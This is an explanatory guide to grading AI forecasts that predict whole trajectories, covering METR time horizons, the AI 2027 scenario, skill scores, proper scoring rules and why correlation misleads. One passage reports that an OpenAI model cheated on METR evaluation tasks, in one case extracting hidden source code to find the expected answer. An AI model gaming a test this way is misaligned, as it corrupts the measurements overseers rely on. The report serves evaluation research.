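# How to score AI forecasts that predict whole trajectories

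## What these forecasts look like and what a score does

A trajectory forecast, which some writers call a structured forecast, predicts a set of related values, such as one quantity over several years or many indicators on one date. Forecasts of artificial intelligence often take this form because people who plan around AI want to know how fast systems will improve and what will have changed by a given year. A yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by December, leaves a grader little to decide, but a trajectory can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another, so its grade depends on which respect the grader measures. Meteorologists call grading forecasts "verification" and have built many of the tools for it. Forecasters of epidemics and economic time series have added others.

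### Four forms of forecast

The simplest trajectory forecast is a curve fitted to past measurements and extended into the future. The best-known one for AI comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, and has time horizon on the vertical axis. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, which means that GPT-4 working alone succeeds about half the time on a software task that takes a skilled person four minutes.

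Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which means a constant doubling time. They estimated that time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). If the trend continues, the horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growth since then has remained exponential but has been faster. METR added much longer tasks to its test in November 2026. For the plot before that update, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

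Anyone can test such a trend line by fixing it at a date and waiting for new results, or by fitting it only to older data and checking it against later results that already exist. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses the second method. It fits the trend only to models released before coding agents changed the market, then compares the line with models measured later.

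The main alternative measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one number per model, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. Its points have no meaning outside the index, so a forecast that it will rise by ten points, unlike a forecast of time horizon, does not translate directly into hours of human work.

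A dated scenario presents its forecast as a story rather than a line on a graph. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through three years, at the end of which AI systems take over coding and then surpass humans altogether. Some of its predictions are numerical, such as the best system solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by mid-2025, and the leading company having $55 billion in annualized revenue by 2026. Others are in prose, and a grader must judge whether they came true before calculating a score. For example, the scenario has companies updating their models "frequently". Its authors counted this as borne out, but a reader objected that they had never said how often that was.

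The group has since graded the first year of its own forecast in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that the measurable quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Its members' expectations have also changed. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, gave 2029 as his median date for full automation of coding. By November he thought that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would come in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). These revisions don't change the grade of *AI 2027*, which is based on the April 2025 text.

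Surveys produce forecasts across many questions, rather than a curve across many dates. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted benchmark scores and company revenues for the end of that year. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best system reached 81%. Together, such answers imply that some indicators will advance faster than others, and this can be wrong even when the respondents' general optimism or caution is justified. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated in the same way. Someone who had predicted equal acceleration everywhere might have been about right on average but wrong about how acceleration varied between tasks.

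When a forecast comes from a simulation rather than a single published line, the grader has to settle beforehand which path to score. The AI Futures Model, from the same group as *AI 2027*, turns assumptions about computing power, research labour and AI's contribution to its own development into a course of events, and each choice of settings gives a different course. With settings picked by hand to match the speed of *AI 2027*, the model reaches time horizons of about a year by the end of 2026. The central path of the group's April 2025 model has the same speed but reaches only about three working weeks, at an 80% success rate. Both paths are meant to represent the same scenario, so a grader who chose between them afterwards could reach almost any verdict.

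### Scores, skill and honest probabilities

A score is a number that a fixed rule computes from a forecast and an outcome. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, gives the example of an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days. If the score is the share of correct days, the forecaster gets 0.83.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because only 105 days were wet. Someone who forecast "no rain" every morning would have been right on the other 260 days and scored 0.71. Such a forecast is called a reference forecast, a simple forecast that the graded one has to beat. Weather services mostly use persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (tomorrow will be like the long-term average). These references make a fair zero point because, as the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *skill* notes,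 they involve no analysis of the weather situation. For AI forecasts, the usual counterparts are "no change" and "the past trend continues".

A skill score is the share of the reference forecast's error that a forecast removes. The lazy forecaster, which is the reference here, was wrong on 105 days and the real one on 61, so the real one removed 44 of the 105 errors, for a skill of 0.42. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was 72% when the prediction began, would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. The forecast missed by 10.5 percentage points, and predicting no change would have missed by 2.5, so the skill is 1 − 10.5/2.5, or −3.2. The forecast got the direction right but still did worse than predicting no change, which can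 be hard to beat over a few months. This is one benchmark on one date, so it doesn't show how accurate the scenario is overall.

A 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so probabilities need their own scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm, usually to base 2, of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same forecast scores 0.51 if the event occurs and 1.74 if it does not.

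Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the best result by reporting what they believe. Take someone who believes 70%. If they report 70%, they can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25, and if they claim certainty it worsens to 0.30. The general case takes one line of algebra. With belief p and report q, the expected Brier score is

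p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, which depends only on the belief, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. Any other report has a worse expected score, so the rule is strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Under it, the same person expects a score of 0.88 by reporting 70% and 1.10 by reporting 90%.

A rule can easily lack this property. If the gap is not squared, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Lower is better, so the rule rewards overclaiming.

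The two proper rules penalize confident mistakes differently. If a forecast gives an event a 1% chance and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic score is 6.64, and it grows without limit as the stated chance approaches zero. The choice between them therefore matters a good deal for forecasts of rare and serious events. Neither rule can score a scenario that comes without probabilities, so a grader has to use errors and skill instead.

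### Shape, size and timing

A trajectory forecast can be wrong in its shape, size or timing. Suppose someone predicts that the share of hospitals using a new diagnostic system will rise slowly at first, climb steeply in the third year, and then level off at 80%. The actual share follows the same shape, but the steep climb comes two years late, in the fifth year, and the share levels off at 40%, half the predicted level. A supplier that had built factories based on this forecast would have too much capacity too soon, yet the forecast would still get a good score if only its shape were scored.

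Scores for patterns come from weather forecasting, where forecasters regularly had to compare the air pressure chart they had drawn for a given day with the one observed. The positions of the highs and lows mattered because differences in pressure from place to place drive the wind. One score meteorologists use for this, S1, compares the pressure differences between neighbouring points on the forecast map with the same differences on the observed map. Another, the anomaly correlation, subtracts the long-term average at each point and then measures how closely the remaining highs and lows correspond.

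*Forecast verification* warns that both scores can miss an error that is the same everywhere on the map. If every value on a perfect forecast map is raised by ten units, S1 does not change, because the differences between neighbours do not change. The version of the anomaly correlation that also removes the map-wide mean stays perfect too.

A pattern score can miss the error in a forecast that runs ten units too high throughout. Meteorologists get a new map every day, so they would notice the error within weeks, and they can report the average error next to the pattern score. AI forecasters also compare a predicted pattern with an observed one, but they have only one history to compare against. The first METR trend rested on 12 models, which are less informative than 12 separate trials because each model was partly a product of what its developers had learned from earlier ones. *AI 2027*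 made 15 quantitative predictions that its authors could grade for 2025, and 7 of them concerned computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolations and scenarios, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because too few predictions have come due to show how far forecasters can be trusted. Small samples also make skill scores unstable.

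The observations are also less reliable. A weather service can usually ignore the error in its thermometers because the error in its forecasts is so much larger. An AI model's time horizon, however, depends on estimates of how long people take to do each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to see how much errors in those estimates matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If that reanalysis holds up, graders can judge a forecast's pace with more confidence than its level on a given date.

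### The order of work

The grader first chooses a measure, a scale and a reference forecast, preferably before the outcome is known. The grader then calculates the forecast's skill at each date along the curve and compares it with the correlation, which may make the forecast look better than the skill scores do. If the question is about the curve's shape, the grader next scores how closely the forecast's shape matches the actual one. The grader then splits the remaining error into size and timing, because a forecast that is only late needs a different correction from one that is too high throughout.

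If the forecaster stated probabilities, the grader applies proper scoring rules to whole paths and separately handles rare events and dates that have not yet arrived. The grader combines indicators measured in different units last, because any way of combining them requires deciding how much each one should count.

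## Choose the measure, the scale and the forecast to beat

Before calculating a score, a grader must choose what to measure, which scale to use for the error, which data to test the forecast on, and which simpler forecast it has to beat. Any of these choices can reverse the verdict. Most of the examples here use METR's time horizons, because METR has published so much about the weaknesses of its own numbers.

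### A measure that somebody will publish

A forecast can be graded only if someone measures the quantity it predicts, which rules out more AI forecasts than one might expect. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Suppose a forecaster predicts how far time horizon will rise for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Checking this requires both numbers for the same systems, and Costa found both for only seven. All 35 systems that anyone can download had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026, so the forecast couldn't be checked on the newest closed systems. Costa chose the systems rather than sampling them, so these shares may not hold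 for the whole field.

The record also draws mostly on one source, METR's time horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%). If METR's tasks suit one kind of model, all 52 results share that bias, and a forecast that agrees with all of them has passed closer to one independent test than 52.

"Time horizon" covers several measures. For one model released in April 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* gives 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%, a gap of two and a half doublings. Horizons vary even more with the kind of task. METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A prediction that AI will handle day-long tasks by 2026 could therefore be right for programming but five or six doublings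 too high for this kind of computer use.

### When the test changes

A trajectory forecast runs for years, and the test often changes before the forecast comes due. METR (2026) replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A forecast of 138 minutes for GPT-5 would have been exactly right on the old tasks but 0.6 doublings too low on the new ones.

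If the new tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a grader could convert old values to new ones with a single multiplication. To test this, Costa took seven models with both estimates and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

A slope b of 1 would mean the two series differ by a constant factor. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so each doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Joining the two series therefore makes progress appear to speed up at the join, partly because the tasks changed. In METR's own figures, for example, the doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones.

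Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The pairs of horizons in METR's January announcement give a slope of about 1.26 rather than 1.206, and Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models measured on both versions. For five doublings on the old tasks, the confidence interval runs from 5.1 to 7.0 doublings on the new ones. It's safer to grade a forecast on the version it was written for, as long as new results on that version keep appearing. If they stop, the grader has to convert between versions and should include the uncertainty of the conversion in the score.

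METR changed its tests again in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast of steady exponential progress would do well on the tasks that a computer can mark, but possibly much worse on these.

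### Outcomes that nobody is sure of

The observed value can be as uncertain as the forecast. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

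The lowest and highest values are about 4.6 doublings apart (log₂(270/11.3)), or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A forecast of 24 hours would be about one doubling too high against the lowest value and at least three and a half too low against the highest, so whether the forecaster was too optimistic or far too cautious depends on the rule on cheating.

Honest results can be uncertain too. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on its private tasks. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR also revises published values. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

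Sometimes a measurement gives only a lower bound. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. A forecast of 10 hours was too low by at least 0.7 doublings, but nobody can tell whether a forecast of 30 hours was too high, too low or correct.

A grader can deal with much of this by writing a rule in advance. The rule might be to use the value on METR's website on a stated date, with METR's standard treatment of cheating, and to leave the forecast ungraded if METR does not endorse a value. The grader can instead score the forecast against every plausible value and report the range of scores. If the forecast beats its reference at every plausible value, the uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict.

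### Minutes, doublings and odds

When a quantity grows exponentially, a score in raw units depends almost entirely on the last few points. Suppose a forecaster predicts horizons of 100 minutes for one year and 1,000 for a later one, and the outcomes are 200 and 2,000. Both forecasts are half the true value, but the errors are 100 and 1,000 minutes, so the second accounts for 99% of the total squared error. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each forecast is one doubling too low, so the two errors count equally.

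The choice of scale can change who wins. Suppose the outcomes are the same, 200 and 2,000 minutes, and Anna predicts 20 and 2,000 while Ben predicts 200 and 1,700. Anna's only error is 180 minutes and Ben's is 300, so Anna wins in minutes. In doublings, Anna's error is 3.3 and Ben's is 0.2, so Ben wins. A company that has to buy capacity for the second year may reasonably prefer Anna's forecast, but anyone who wants to know how well the two understood the pace of progress should prefer Ben's.

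The forecaster also needs to know the scale in advance, because it affects the best single number to give. Someone who thinks 100 and 400 minutes are equally likely minimizes the expected squared error in minutes by answering 250, the ordinary average. The best answer is 200 if the squared error is measured in doublings instead, because 200 is one doubling from each.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, because infections also grow exponentially. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse and colleagues (2023) argue for transforming case counts before scoring them, such as by taking logarithms, so that the score reflects relative error and how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate. They tested this on COVID-19 forecasts for European countries, first adding one to every count because zero has no logarithm. The ranking of the forecasting models changed, because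 the log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the fall after a peak.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of task length can differ in difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that is off by a factor of two between 2 and 30 minutes is weaker evidence of how well the forecaster understands AI ability than the same error above 30 minutes.

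Percentages need another scale because they stop at 100. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both gains of nine points, but the first cuts failures from 50 questions in 100 to 41, while the second cuts them from ten to one. The logit scale uses the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps growing as p approaches 100%. In base 2, one unit is a doubling of the odds, so the first gain is about 0.5 doublings and the second about 3.5. On this scale, the *AI 2027* prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best system reached 74.5%, was off by about one doubling. Its skill against "no change" is −4.2, compared with −3.2 on the percentage scale. The logit has no value at exactly 0% or 100%, so a grader needs a rule for those scores as well.

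Whether two versions of a test look comparable can depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale the slope between them was 0.976, close to the 1 expected if the new exam were harder for every system by the same amount. In raw percentages it was 1.312, which would suggest that the new exam also widened the differences between systems. Six systems are too few to prove the logit scale right: the interval for its slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa also warns that MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in content as well as difficulty. The logit is still a sensible default for percentages.

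### A good fit is not a good forecast

The choice of data matters most when a forecaster uses a curve's close fit to past results as evidence about the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs and then levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

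The authors say that this comparison isn't rigorous. They measured both errors on the data used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two. They also compared errors in the horizons themselves, which favours the sigmoid because they had fitted it to minimize squared error in the horizons, while METR had fitted the exponential to minimize squared error in their logarithms. They said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they didn't claim that their own forecast was rigorous.

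Later estimates exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. The curve's inflection point is in mid-2025, when leading models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so this one levels off near 200 minutes. The newest model in the fit was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had estimated at 162 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 289 minutes on the same tasks, though the confidence interval included 200. In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on new tasks, with a confidence interval starting at 5 hours, well above the ceiling. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which is too little to explain the gap.

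This doesn't refute the paper's two-sigmoid model, which has one sigmoid for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. That model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. The Time Horizon 1.1 series ends with models released in April 2026, so it can't yet distinguish between the two forecasts.

Fitting a curve means choosing parameters that make its error on the available data small, so a small error there is partly a result of the method. A polynomial with 15 coefficients can pass exactly through 15 points and still be far off for the following month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data can give sigmoids very different ceilings, because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential.

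The exponential warrants the same suspicion. METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, but that didn't guarantee that the pace would hold. A forecast's skill can be measured only on outcomes that the forecaster had not seen when finalizing it. Fitting the curve without recent results and then testing it on them helps, but this is weaker evidence than waiting for new results, because the person who chooses the type of curve usually knows how the recent ones turned out.

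### The forecast to beat

For a growing quantity, a forecast that continues the earlier trend is usually harder to beat than one that assumes no change, but the scorer has to specify the period used to estimate that trend. METR's January 2026 figures alone include doubling times of 196 days (since 2019), 131 days (since 2023) and 89 days (since 2024). A third option is to use someone else's published forecast as the reference.

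Suppose that in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out with a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, a forecaster predicts a horizon of 40 hours one year later. If the outcome is 60 hours, the forecast is 0.58 doublings too low. The skill scores below all use errors in doublings.

| Reference forecast | Predicted horizon | Skill of the 40-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, at its ceiling | about 3.3 hours | 0.86 |
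| No change | 5.3 hours | 0.83 |
| Trend since 2019 | 19 hours | 0.64 |
| Trend since 2023 | 37 hours | 0.17 |
| Trend since 2024 | 92 hours | 0.04 |

The same forecast looks excellent in the first two rows and barely useful in the last. Beating "no change" shows that the forecaster expected growth and did not greatly overestimate it. Almost any sensible forecast would do that over a year of rapid progress, but it can be difficult when a benchmark is close to its ceiling.

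Beating the earlier trend shows more, because the forecaster must have anticipated a change of pace that extending the old trend would have missed. But a trend fitted to old, slow years may be easy to beat. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, all eight later leading models came out above the trend that preceded them. The length of the past period should therefore be justified, for instance by matching it to the length of the forecast. So should the choice to start the extended trend from the latest measured value or from the fitted line.

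Comparing two rival forecasts shows only which was closer, and both may have been poor. It is still the right comparison for a reader choosing between two views of AI progress, provided that both forecasters predicted the same quantity for the same date and had the same information. A forecaster writing in February 2026 had nearly a year more data than one writing in March 2025.

For a quantity that has grown exponentially for years, the best main reference is a forecast that continues the recent trend. Skill against a no-change forecast is also easy to report, and it helps readers judge whether the trend itself was a good forecast.

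### Put the choices in writing

Two sets of tasks, two success rates, three ways of treating cheating, two scales and the five references in the table give 120 possible scores for one forecast. A grader who knows the outcome can find a flattering or damning score without making an arithmetic mistake, and may do so without noticing.

Costa therefore recommends that forecasters publish the exact target and benchmark version along with the date they predict, and say how they will convert results if the version changes. They should also specify the model's tools and computing budget, describe gaps in the data and shared sources, and freeze the scoring method. A usable record can be short, as in this example: "50% time horizon on METR's 1.1 tasks, highest value for any public model on METR's website on 31 January 2027, cheating counted as failure; error in doublings; reference is the trend since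 2023, continued from the latest value on the day of the forecast."

Many forecasts people now want to grade came without such a record, and their outcomes are already known. The grader should follow whatever the forecaster's text specifies and calculate the score under each reasonable reading of the rest. If the forecast beats its reference under nearly all of these readings, the missing details hardly matter. If the result depends on the scale or the treatment of cheating, the grader should report that instead of picking one number.

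## Calculate skill along a curve and see what correlation misses

Once the grader has fixed the measure, the scale and the reference, a forecast curve and its outcome are two rows of numbers. Correlation can mislead as a way to compare them, though it is easy to calculate in a spreadsheet and has a clear maximum of 1. When a quantity keeps growing, almost every forecast of growth correlates highly with the outcome, including some that are no better than predicting no progress at all.

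### One outcome, four forecasts

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour today, and the horizon then doubles in each of four periods, to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. In doublings since the start, the outcome is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Four people had forecast it:

- Forecast A is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. It grows at twice the real speed and ends at 256 hours.
- Forecast B is −1, 0, 1, 2, 3. It reaches every value one period late.
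- Forecast C is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2. It grows at half the real speed and ends at 4 hours.
- Forecast D is 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4. It climbs in jumps but is never more than half a doubling from the outcome.

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. With f for the forecast and o for the outcome at each of n dates,

mean squared error = Σ(f − o)² / n.

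A's errors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings. Their squares add up to 30, so the mean squared error is 6. The reference here is "no change", which predicts 0 at every date. It misses by the same amounts as A in the other direction, so its mean squared error is also 6. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the reference),

which for A is 1 − 6/6 = 0.

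Skill calculated from squared errors differs from skill calculated from plain errors, as in the SWE-bench example, so a grader should say which kind of error they used. C halves the reference's error at every date, so its skill is 0.5 with plain errors and 0.75 with squared errors. Squared errors have the advantage that a little algebra can split them into parts with separate meanings.

Pearson's correlation coefficient, the usual kind, starts by subtracting each row's own average, written f̄ and ō:

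r = Σ(f − f̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²].

The numerator is large when the forecast and outcome rise above and fall below their averages on the same dates. The denominator removes the units and keeps r between −1 and 1. For D, r is 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Skill against "no change" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice the speed) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B (one period late) | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
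| C (half the speed) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| D (uneven, right level) | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

D is the best forecast but has the lowest correlation, while A, which ends 240 hours too high, ties for the highest. This happens because r measures each value relative to its row's average, in units of that row's spread. Adding a constant to a forecast, as in B, or multiplying it by a positive constant, as in A and C, therefore leaves r unchanged. D's r is lower because its values don't lie on a straight line when plotted against the outcome.

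Skill at each date shows how a forecast fared along the way. A scores 0 at every date after the start, and C scores 0.75. B scores 0 at the first date after the start, then 0.75, 0.89 and 0.94. B stays one doubling too low throughout, but its skill rises because the error of "no change" grows with every period. Rising skill scores may therefore mean only that the reference is getting worse, so the grader should show the errors next to them. Skill is undefined at the starting date, where "no change" is exactly right. For a single score over the whole curve, the grader should average the squared errors first and then divide. Averaging B's four separate scores would give 0.64 instead of 0.83, because the early date, when the reference was hard to beat, would count as much as the last.

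### Where the lost skill goes

A formula from weather forecasting relates skill to correlation and explains the difference between them. Murphy and Epstein used it to examine forecasts of pressure patterns in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (1989). A year earlier, Murphy had split skill scores in a similar way and written that the results documented "fundamental deficiencies in the correlation coefficient as a measure of performance".

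The simplest version uses the average of the outcomes as its reference. In the example that means predicting 2 at every date, which gives a mean squared error of 2. Nobody could have issued this forecast beforehand, because it depends on the outcomes, but it makes the algebra short. (Murphy and Epstein used a historical average instead, which adds one more term for the difference between that average and the one in the sample.)

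Write s_f and s_o for the standard deviations of the forecast and the outcome, and b for the mean error, f̄ − ō. The average of a set of squared errors equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so

mean squared error = b² + s_f² + s_o² − 2 r s_f s_o.

The reference's mean squared error is s_o². Dividing by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives

skill = 2r(s_f/s_o) − (s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)²,

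and completing the square gives

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)².

Skill is the squared correlation minus two penalties. Meteorologists call the penalty that contains s_f/s_o the conditional bias. It is zero only if the forecast's ups and downs are the right size for its correlation. The penalty that contains b is the unconditional bias, which is nonzero whenever the forecast is too high or too low on average.

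| Forecast | Squared correlation | Penalty for spread | Penalty for mean error | Skill against the observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Calculating the skill directly as 1 − (mean squared error / 2) gives the same final column. The scores are lower than those against "no change" because the observed mean is harder to beat here, but the forecasts rank in the same order.

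Forecast A made one mistake, growing twice as fast as it should have, and the formula penalizes it for both its spread and its mean. Any growth forecast that starts at the right value and then rises too fast will have too much spread and be too high on average. The penalties therefore describe the error without identifying its causes. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) varies the mean, spread and correlation independently to see how two weather scores respond, but acknowledges that these three properties change together in many situations.

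Economists have used nearly the same split since 1969. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz divided the mean squared error into a mean component, a slope component and a residual. A's error of 6 doublings squared has a mean component of 4 and a slope component of 2, while D's error of 0.2 is all residual. Their version needs no reference, so a grader can use it to diagnose a forecast before deciding what the forecast had to beat.

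When the penalties are small, correlation is a reasonable guide to skill. *Forecast verification* gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts with a correlation of 0.91 and a mean error of 0.8°C. Their skill is 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.80, slightly less than the squared correlation of 0.836.

### Potential skill

Murphy and Epstein concluded that the squared correlation measures a forecast's potential skill rather than its actual skill. The potential is what the forecast would have achieved after somebody had corrected its level and its spread. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, show this by fitting a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast:

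corrected forecast = ō + r(s_o/s_f)(f − f̄).

Substituting this into the skill score gives r². In the example, the correction halves A's predictions, adds one doubling to B's and doubles C's, after which all three match the outcome. D's fitted line already has a slope of 1 and no constant, so the correction changes nothing and D's skill stays at 0.9. Ranking the four by correlation therefore ranks them after their predictions have been corrected using the outcome.

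Potential skill can still help developers diagnose a forecasting model. If the squared correlation is high but the skill is low, they should check the level and spread of the model's forecasts. If both are low, rescaling won't help much and the model needs better information. Murphy and Epstein compared potential and actual skill for a small sample of forecasts of geopotential height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given value. After about four days, actual skill was considerably below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The model kept predicting weather features at ranges where it could no longer predict them successfully, and each misplaced high or low added to the error.

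By this formula, a forecast with the right average and the same spread as the outcome has a skill of r² − (r − 1)², or 2r − 1. A correlation of 0.5 then means zero skill. Halving the forecast's departures from its average would raise the skill to 0.25, the square of the correlation. The squared correlation is therefore less misleading to report than the correlation, even as a measure of potential skill. Murphy and Epstein argued for squaring it, but Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, note that the suggestion did not catch on.

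More recent work allows corrections other than a straight line. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) divides the expected error into three parts:

error = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is how much the outcomes vary, discrimination is how well the forecast separates high outcomes from low ones, and miscalibration is the error that would be removed by replacing each forecast value with the average outcome that follows it. D needs no correction because its two predictions of 0.5 came before outcomes of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and its two predictions of 2.5 came before outcomes of 2 and 3, which average 2.5. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses the same three-part split for AI weather models.

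With thousands of weather forecasts, a grader can reliably estimate the average outcome after each forecast value. On a short growth curve, most forecast values occur only once, so that average is just the single outcome. If the correction can follow any rule, it can make any forecast with five different values perfect, even one that predicted a decline. A straight-line correction is safer for a curve with few dates because it has only two numbers to adjust, but it can still make a poor forecast look good. With two dates, r is always 1 or −1 unless the forecast or the outcomes are flat. With five, a forecast unrelated to the outcomes gets a squared correlation of 0.25 on average, if every order of the outcomes was equally likely.

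### Rising curves almost always correlate

Outcomes on a growth curve tend to come in rising order, which inflates the correlation much further. In a series that rises steadily, the early values are below the average and the late ones are above it. If the forecast also rises, the two sets of deviations have the same sign at most dates, whatever caused either series to rise. For example, a child who is 7 at the start of the example and has a birthday in every period is 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 at the five dates, and those ages have a correlation of exactly 1 with the number of doublings in AI time horizon.

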